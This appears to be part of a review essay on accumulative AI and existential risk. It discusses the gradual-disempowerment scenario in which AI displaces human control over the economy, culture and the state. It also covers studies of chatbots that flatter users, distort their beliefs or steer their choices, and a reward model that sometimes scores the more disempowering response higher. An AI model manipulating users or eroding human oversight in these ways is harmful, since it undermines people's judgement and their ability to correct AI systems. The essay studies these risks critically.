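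In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the London School of Economics philosopher Vredenburgh replies to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, using the accumulative hypothesis, though it is untested, to expose a mistake in their simpler model. Their model describes four ways humanity could survive powerful AI, any one of which is enough to keep humanity safe: technical obstacles stop AI's progress, society bans it, its goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or people reliably keep dangerous systems in check.

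Vredenburgh objects that a halt in AI progress may protect humanity from decisive risks but not from accumulative ones. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, banks, armies and governments could go on installing existing systems and become more fragile as a result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that technical obstacles stop progress. The model would count all 30% as survival. But if widespread use of weaker AI still carried a 10% chance of an accumulative catastrophe, only 27% would count as survival.

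She also doubts that accidents would give enough warning. A serious AI accident might persuade the public to support a ban, as nuclear accidents have turned people against nuclear power. But a connected system may absorb one shock after another until it is close to failing. Before the last financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure prompted stricter rules.

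Cautious regulators might not step in either, because each new use of AI adds so little risk. If 1,000 uses each carried an independent 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 9.5%, but a regulator who judged them one at a time could reasonably approve them all. Vredenburgh points out that decisive risks can build up in the same way if companies release a long series of AI systems that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

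### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a pathway that requires no collapse or triggering event. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. People influence these systems when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Companies and governments also need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so even selfish leaders have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

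| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers earn money and spend it, so companies profit by making what people want | Less money goes to workers, and companies increasingly cater to AI systems |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems create and spread ideas, including ones that harm people |
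| State | Governments need taxes, cooperation, and people willing to serve as soldiers and police | AI provides the revenue and much of the security force |

The accumulative pathway can unfold without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that does not, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fall behind its rivals. The effects also spread from one part of society to another. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can lobby against regulation and pay for advertising that makes people more comfortable with AI.

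At first, people might be better off. If the economy grew tenfold while workers' share of income fell from 60% to 12%, workers would earn twice as much as before but would have much less say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. An early rise in wages would not rule this out, since in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for a while before they collapse.

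A remedy for one system may weaken another. If machines did most of the work, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Oil-rich states already have a milder version of this problem, since governments funded by oil revenue have less reason to listen to their citizens.

Unlike the perfect storm, gradual disempowerment includes a reason why the loss might be permanent. A state with a fully automated army and administration would have no soldiers to refuse orders or officials to change sides. Strikes and elections would be little help, because people would have lost their influence through the failure of those same methods.

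Delay could also make reversal harder. If people lost bargaining power every decade, their chance of regaining influence might keep shrinking, just as survivors' chance of rebuilding could shrink if failed attempts used up fuel or soil.

Kulveit and colleagues do not show that the chance of recovery would keep falling. For the loss to be permanent, AI would have to replace people in nearly every role that gives them leverage, and the automated economy would have to maintain itself without them. There would also have to be no powerful state, company or AI system that ever had both the means and a reason to give people their influence back. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who hand decisions to AI may still be able to overrule it, replace it or change the rules, and that they have not permanently lost control as long as they can.

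A small group of owners might also keep control of the AI systems. That could be terrible for everyone else, but humans would still be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that ownership may not be enough to keep power. England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth, yet they lost power to entrepreneurs who made better use of the new technology.

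Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely any of this is. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement in 2024 was that there is about a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces how capable AI could lead to job losses that leave people unable to afford necessities, but assigns no probabilities. Chin also defines "gradual loss of control" in Kasirzadeh's terms, as a process that ends in a critical event, but illustrates it with the economic decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which needs no such event. Combining the two hides an important difference, because many people might not notice a slow loss of influence, whereas a sudden collapse would alert them to the danger.

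### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts include too little about how societies would respond and portray people as losing power without organising. History suggests that people would resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811–1812 and farm workers did when they destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America fought for rules on the use of AI in film and television. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, partly because many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

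Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would proceed in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the United States, while China's government keeps tight control over AI companies. People may also act on what they expect AI to do long before it does it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect the technology. A widely believed prediction of disempowerment could then help prevent it.

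Jedlička overstates part of this criticism when he writes that both accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Kasirzadeh mentions stabilising feedback and warns that it may at some point become too weak. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and revolt, and explain why each might fail. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. Conflict could also make matters worse, since riots and political violence wear down a society's resilience.

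His argument works better against the claim that disempowerment would be permanent. If even one large country kept people in charge, it could show others an alternative and perhaps help them change course. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would fall behind. If two economies started out equal, and one grew by 2% a year with people in charge while the other grew by 5% without them, the automated economy would be more than four times as large after fifty years. No one knows whether removing people would raise growth by that much, and the country with the smaller economy might still be able to defend itself. Jedlička accepts that some futures could end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt.

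### What researchers have measured

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use research on social media to work out which effects of AI to look for. One study they cite found that people who received more positive reactions to expressions of moral outrage went on to express more of it. Each post might be acceptable on its own, so a moderator who checked posts one at a time would miss the pattern. But the effects of social media vary widely from person to person. In a study of adolescents, heavier use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

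The evidence on chatbots is also mixed. In a 2026 study, three weeks of conversations with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-life social interactions. A four-week randomised trial found no significant differences between kinds of chatbot conversation in the outcomes it measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to do worse, but this may be because lonely or unhappy people used it more. Other research found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. In a controlled debate study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the people it was trying to persuade.

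Li and colleagues describe how these effects might reinforce one another. For example, a chatbot flatters a user, who returns and reveals more, and the chatbot then uses what it has learned to steer the user's choices. They stress that no study has established the whole loop. Their idea of accumulative risk is much broader than Kasirzadeh's, because it includes harms to individual users that would never threaten humanity.

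In the largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace users' moral judgements, or lead users to act against their own values. An AI model rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's.

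About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because the chatbot agreed that a conspiracy was targeting the user. Signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. Some users sent AI-written messages and later regretted it. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice do not always tell it. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,100 would mean almost 48,000 such conversations daily.

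Moderate or severe potential for such harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any topic, and in less than 1% of those about software development. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The AI may have changed, but so may the kinds of people who submitted ratings or how much they trusted the AI.

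Users also rated these conversations more positively than average, and developers use human preferences to train AI systems. When Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores chatbot responses for use in training, it sometimes gave the more disempowering response the higher score. Training on such preferences could therefore make the problem worse, even if nobody intended it. But the study did not show that such training caused the rise over time.

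Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish what they measured from that paper's scenario, which they describe as more permanent and structural. Someone who sends an apology written by AI may regret it the next day, but can still vote, change jobs and write the next one without help. Millions of such cases would be a serious problem, but would not amount to a loss of human control over the economy or the state.

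Researchers have no agreed way to measure that larger loss. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. But a rise in these measures would not show whether AI was helping people decide or deciding for them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even for military AI, researchers need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It also warns that people might not detect the loss until they had already ceded their authority.

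Evidence that AI can do harm, even suddenly, does not show that the harm is irreversible. Chin's historical example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when interacting trading programs helped cut the US stock market's value by almost $1 trillion. Automated trading had spread over several years, and the crash took only minutes. This fits the accumulative pattern quite well, except that prices rebounded in less than half an hour.

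To show irreversibility, researchers would need evidence that people were losing the ability to go back. Kulveit and colleagues describe one way this could happen: when people expect AI to take over a job, fewer of them train for it, and employers stop teaching it. Researchers could test for this by switching off an AI system for a day and recording how much of the work the staff could still do. If a hospital managed 90% of its usual work in one year's test and 40% five years later, that would be better evidence of a growing obstacle to recovery than any number of harmful conversations. Even then, the hospital could train new staff, and the loss would become permanent only if nobody anywhere could ever do so again.

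## What the distinction changes in prevention and priorities

A government that worried only about existential hazards would track large asteroids and try to stop anyone from building a deadlier virus. If ordinary shocks to a weakened world could also lead to an existentially adverse outcome, the government can also make society less vulnerable, limit how much a single shock can reach, and help future survivors rebuild. These measures cost money that it could have spent on the hazards themselves.

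### Measures that work against many dangers

Liu and colleagues argue that adaptation can start now, although people tend to think of it as something survivors do after a catastrophe. Farmers can plant a wider range of staple crops, making the food supply less vulnerable to any one disease. Hospitals and power companies can use different software, which reduces their exposure to a single fault. Preparing for recovery might mean storing seeds, hand tools and printed manuals in many different places. Liu and colleagues make an exception for the most extreme hazards, which people could only confront directly.

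*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, points out that civil defence and capable government help against many dangers, possibly all of them. Such general measures may also help against dangers nobody has foreseen, whereas a system for deflecting asteroids is of little use against anything else.

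Suppose six dangers each contribute half a percentage point of existential risk. Eliminating one removes 0.5 points. Making societies resilient enough that each danger is a fifth less likely to end in permanent ruin removes 0.6 points. If one of the six is a giant asteroid, against which resilience wouldn't help, the second figure drops to 0.5 and the two policies reduce risk equally. This comparison assumes that the dangers are the same size, but people who want to concentrate on a few hazards usually think some are much larger than others.

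### Fixes that mislead or backfire

Liu and colleagues worry that a narrow technical fix, such as expanding vaccine production or subsidising technical research on AI safety, could give politicians a false sense of security. Both measures may be indispensable, but a government that wanted to avoid harder reforms could point to them and claim to have dealt with the problem. Liu and colleagues call this "symbolic" safety. They present it as a possibility and do not cite a case in which it has happened. Flood defences show that it is plausible, since a levee can encourage people to build behind it, and more homes then flood when water comes over the top.

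They go further and say that preventing nuclear war would be a hollow achievement if social strife or ecosystem collapse ruined humanity a few decades later. That seems too harsh, because preventing the war could save billions of lives and would give people those decades to work on the other problems.

A remedy can also create a new danger, which Liu and colleagues compare to iatrogenesis, the medical term for harm caused by treatment. AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal where a nuclear power hides its weapons and make that country fear losing them in a surprise attack. If such a system cut the existential risk from pandemics by 0.5 points but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by 0.7 points, it would make humanity less safe.

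Cremer and Kemp call this kind of danger "response risk" and are particularly worried about emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the law allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. A government that believed extinction was at stake could justify far more. The problem may be worse for accumulating harms than for sudden ones. A war or an epidemic eventually ends, but a government that treated disinformation as an existential threat could claim emergency powers for as long as disinformation continued.

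Cremer and Kemp want the field to take bans on dangerous technology more seriously. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of such techniques and seems to have reduced research into them. This shows that states can give up a technology. But weather weapons had few commercial uses, and governments would find it much harder to give up a technology that companies were making money from.

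### Two kinds of oversight for AI

Kasirzadeh proposes combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that monitor accumulating harms. The central oversight would resemble the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. It would monitor advanced AI development internationally, set strict rules for developers and coordinate emergency responses. Each body in the network would watch one sector and share its findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

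Sharing findings matters because regulators could together spot a danger that each might overlook alone. Suppose the regulators of banks, hospitals and power companies each find that 30% of their firms rely on the same AI supplier. Each might consider that tolerable in its own sector. If they shared their findings, they would see that one fault could hit all three sectors on the same day, when hospitals would most need electricity and power companies would most need to pay for repairs.

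Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie, so it is less clear when the monitors should raise an alarm. Nobody yet knows how to combine reports of lost jobs, manipulated voters and hacked power stations into a single level of danger. If 20 bodies each had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm in any year, there would be a 64% chance of at least one a year, and governments might soon stop listening. A register of shared suppliers would be useful even without a threshold, because a regulator could require hospitals to keep a backup.

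### If everything is existential

Liu and colleagues count greeting customs that bring people close enough to spread disease among their existential vulnerabilities, and overfishing among their existential exposures. Either could make some disaster worse, but so could bad roads, poor schools and most of the other problems governments deal with. The main objection to widening the field beyond existential hazards is that if distrust, inequality and weak institutions are all existential, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do first.

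Careful use of the terms answers part of it. Distrust is a vulnerability, not an existential hazard, and a distrustful world is not an existentially adverse outcome, because people could learn to trust one another again. Liu and colleagues invite confusion by applying "existential" to vulnerabilities as well as to hazards and outcomes.

That still leaves a very long list of vulnerabilities, and governments need a way to rank them. Cremer and Kemp think it is naive to ask whether something is an existential risk. They would ask how much it raises the overall likelihood of human extinction, given the present state of the world, and by what plausible pathway. Governments can ask the same question about other existentially adverse outcomes. If better relations between nuclear powers would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, and giving up handshakes would reduce it by a millionth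 of a percentage point, governments can give handshakes a low priority without first agreeing on whether they count as an existential risk.

Such estimates would be very rough, like Ord's guess at how much war between great powers adds to existential risk, but they would often be enough to rank conditions. If two conditions seem to differ in importance by a factor of a thousand, their order would stay the same even if each estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. Rough estimates are much less useful for ranking conditions that seem about equally important, as many social conditions probably do.

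Anyone who calls a condition existentially important should explain how it could lead to a permanent loss. The judgements in this table are tentative, but they show that the two tests can give different results.

| Condition | Effect on total risk today | Route to a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust between nuclear powers | Possibly large, since it makes war more likely and cooperation harder | Indirect, through a war from which survivors could not recover |
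| Inequality within countries | Unclear | Weak, because later generations could reduce it |
| Depletion of easily reached coal | Small while industry survives | Fairly direct, because the coal will not return on any useful timescale |
| Armies that need no human soldiers | Unclear, but could grow quickly | Fairly direct, because nobody would be left to refuse orders |

Inequality does badly on the second test even though it harms far more people today than the depletion of coal does. Governments still have good reasons to reduce it, most of which don't depend on existential risk. The existential argument makes more difference to measures that hardly anyone would otherwise fund, such as research on how to feed people if sunlight were blocked.

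### Whether a few hazards matter most

The case for concentrating on a few hazards starts from how much humanity could lose. Bostrom argued that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives. In a passage that Cremer and Kemp quote, he warned against spending limited resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Ord would devote some resources to catastrophes that could worsen existential risk indirectly, but he gives priority to direct risks.

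Bostrom's argument about value does not favour hazards over conditions, because a reduction in existential risk is worth the same however people achieve it. The case for prioritising hazards also requires that a few of them account for most of the risk and that people can do something about them. Ord's estimates support the first claim, since unaligned AI accounts for about 10 of his 17 percentage points of risk this century. Reducing the AI risk by a fifth would remove 2 points, while reducing all other risks by a fifth would remove only about 1.3. If his estimate for AI were a tenth as high, the case for general measures would be much stronger.

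Karin Kuhlemann argued in 2019 that the field does not give risks attention in proportion to their size. She distinguished "sexy" risks, which are sudden, easy to picture and often technological, from "unsexy" ones, which build up gradually, have messy causes and come largely from ordinary behaviour. Her main example of a neglected risk is overpopulation. She is probably right that people prefer to think about dramatic events, and a neglected danger may be easier to reduce. But neglect is not evidence that a danger is large. It is also not obvious how overpopulation would cause a permanent loss, especially since the United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak in the 2080s.

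In a criticism they first published in 2021, Cremer and Kemp object to the method of listing hazards and asking whether each could kill everyone, because hazards interact with one another and with the weaknesses of the societies they strike. They think this method favours speculative dangers. Researchers have a lot of data on climate change, which limits the stories they can tell about it, but they can still imagine many ways for a future AI to kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate existential risks from other global catastrophes, given that economists struggle to forecast economic output even a year ahead.

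Cremer and Kemp have a point about imagination, but it also applies to accumulating harms. A chain from disinformation to distrust, failed government and permanent collapse leaves plenty of room for invention. They do not want researchers to stop studying hazards, but they suggest that the field might set a minimum standard of plausibility so that far-fetched risks do not take up its resources. A fair standard would exclude badly argued accumulative pathways as well as hazards.

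Much of this disagreement is therefore about facts that nobody knows well, such as how unequal the dangers are and how much making societies sturdier would reduce them. For now, it makes sense to work directly on hazards that would overwhelm any society, and to choose general measures that are cheap or worth having anyway.

### What official assessments look for

Willis and colleagues organised their assessment around the hazards that Congress listed in the 2022 law, which also required the US government to assess the risk from them over the next 30 years. Each hazard has its own chapter, with AI representing emerging technologies. The assessment found that global catastrophic risk had been rising overall and would probably keep rising over the next decade, although the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes would stay the same or fall.

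Willis and colleagues' report is closer to Liu and colleagues' approach than its table of contents suggests. They explain the rise in risk less by the list of hazards than by technological change, the state of global governance, failures of human development that threaten social stability, and interactions among the hazards. For example, a severe pandemic might leave governments too unstable to cooperate on deflecting an asteroid. They also count slow harms as catastrophic risks, and mention that AI could gradually bring about a collapse as people build it into critical infrastructure.

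The list of hazards still affects the recommendations, which include ways to make each hazard less likely, interrupt it, reduce the damage and help people recover. The entry for recovery from an AI catastrophe is "not applicable", because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. But people can prepare for some failures without knowing what will cause them. A town that can run its water pumps by hand will cope better when the control system fails, whether the cause is a misaligned AI, a criminal or a faulty update.

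Stauffer and colleagues also started from hazards in their 2023 note for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, but they wanted to know which ones could escalate when they hit vulnerable and exposed societies. They cut their inventory of 302 hazards to ten using a literature review, 254 survey responses from experts in groups linked to the UN office, and two online consultations, one before the survey and one after. For each hazard, they calculated the share of respondents who thought it could escalate into a global catastrophe. All 26 people who answered about international armed conflict thought it could, while opinion on flash floods was split 38 to 39.

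The ten hazards with the most agreement were:

- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, and radiation
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- infrastructure disruption and failures of internet-connected devices
- volcanic gases and aerosols

Antimicrobial resistance is an example of a harm that accumulates. Each unnecessary course of antibiotics does very little damage, but together these courses help bacteria evolve resistance, and doctors then have fewer ways to treat the next outbreak. An estimated 4.95 million deaths in 2019 were associated with resistant bacteria.

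However, the ranking is a weak guide to priorities. Agreement that a hazard could escalate doesn't measure how likely it is to do so or how bad the result would be. Stauffer and colleagues excluded hazards with fewer than five responses, but a hazard with five votes out of five would still rank above one with 49 out of 50. The top ten included algal blooms but not asteroids, which would surprise most people who study extinction.

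Stauffer and colleagues' analysis of what these hazards have in common is more useful. The hazards tend to spread quickly across borders, overwhelm emergency services and erode the trust that governments need to respond together. A government could plan for these effects without knowing which hazard would come next. Stauffer and colleagues recommend looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that stop a disaster from growing. An example would be an agreement among grain exporters to keep selling in a bad year, since export bans in 2007–2008 turned a feared shortage into a real one. They also think the central parts of governments should take charge of these risks, because disaster agencies already have enough to do.

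Neither assessment measures how vulnerable the world is. The European Commission's INFORM Risk Index estimates vulnerability for individual countries, as a guide to where humanitarian crises are likely. It scores each country from 0 to 10 on hazard and exposure, on vulnerability and on lack of coping capacity, then takes the cube root of the product of the three scores. A country that scores 8 on hazard and exposure and 2 on each of the others has an overall risk of 3.2. If its vulnerability score rose to 6 and the other scores stayed the same, its risk would be 4.6.

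An index like this could help show whether vulnerability is accumulating in many countries at once. But averaging the scores would not show how much those countries depend on the same things. Two countries might both score well because they can easily import food, yet go hungry in the same year because they buy it from the same exporter.
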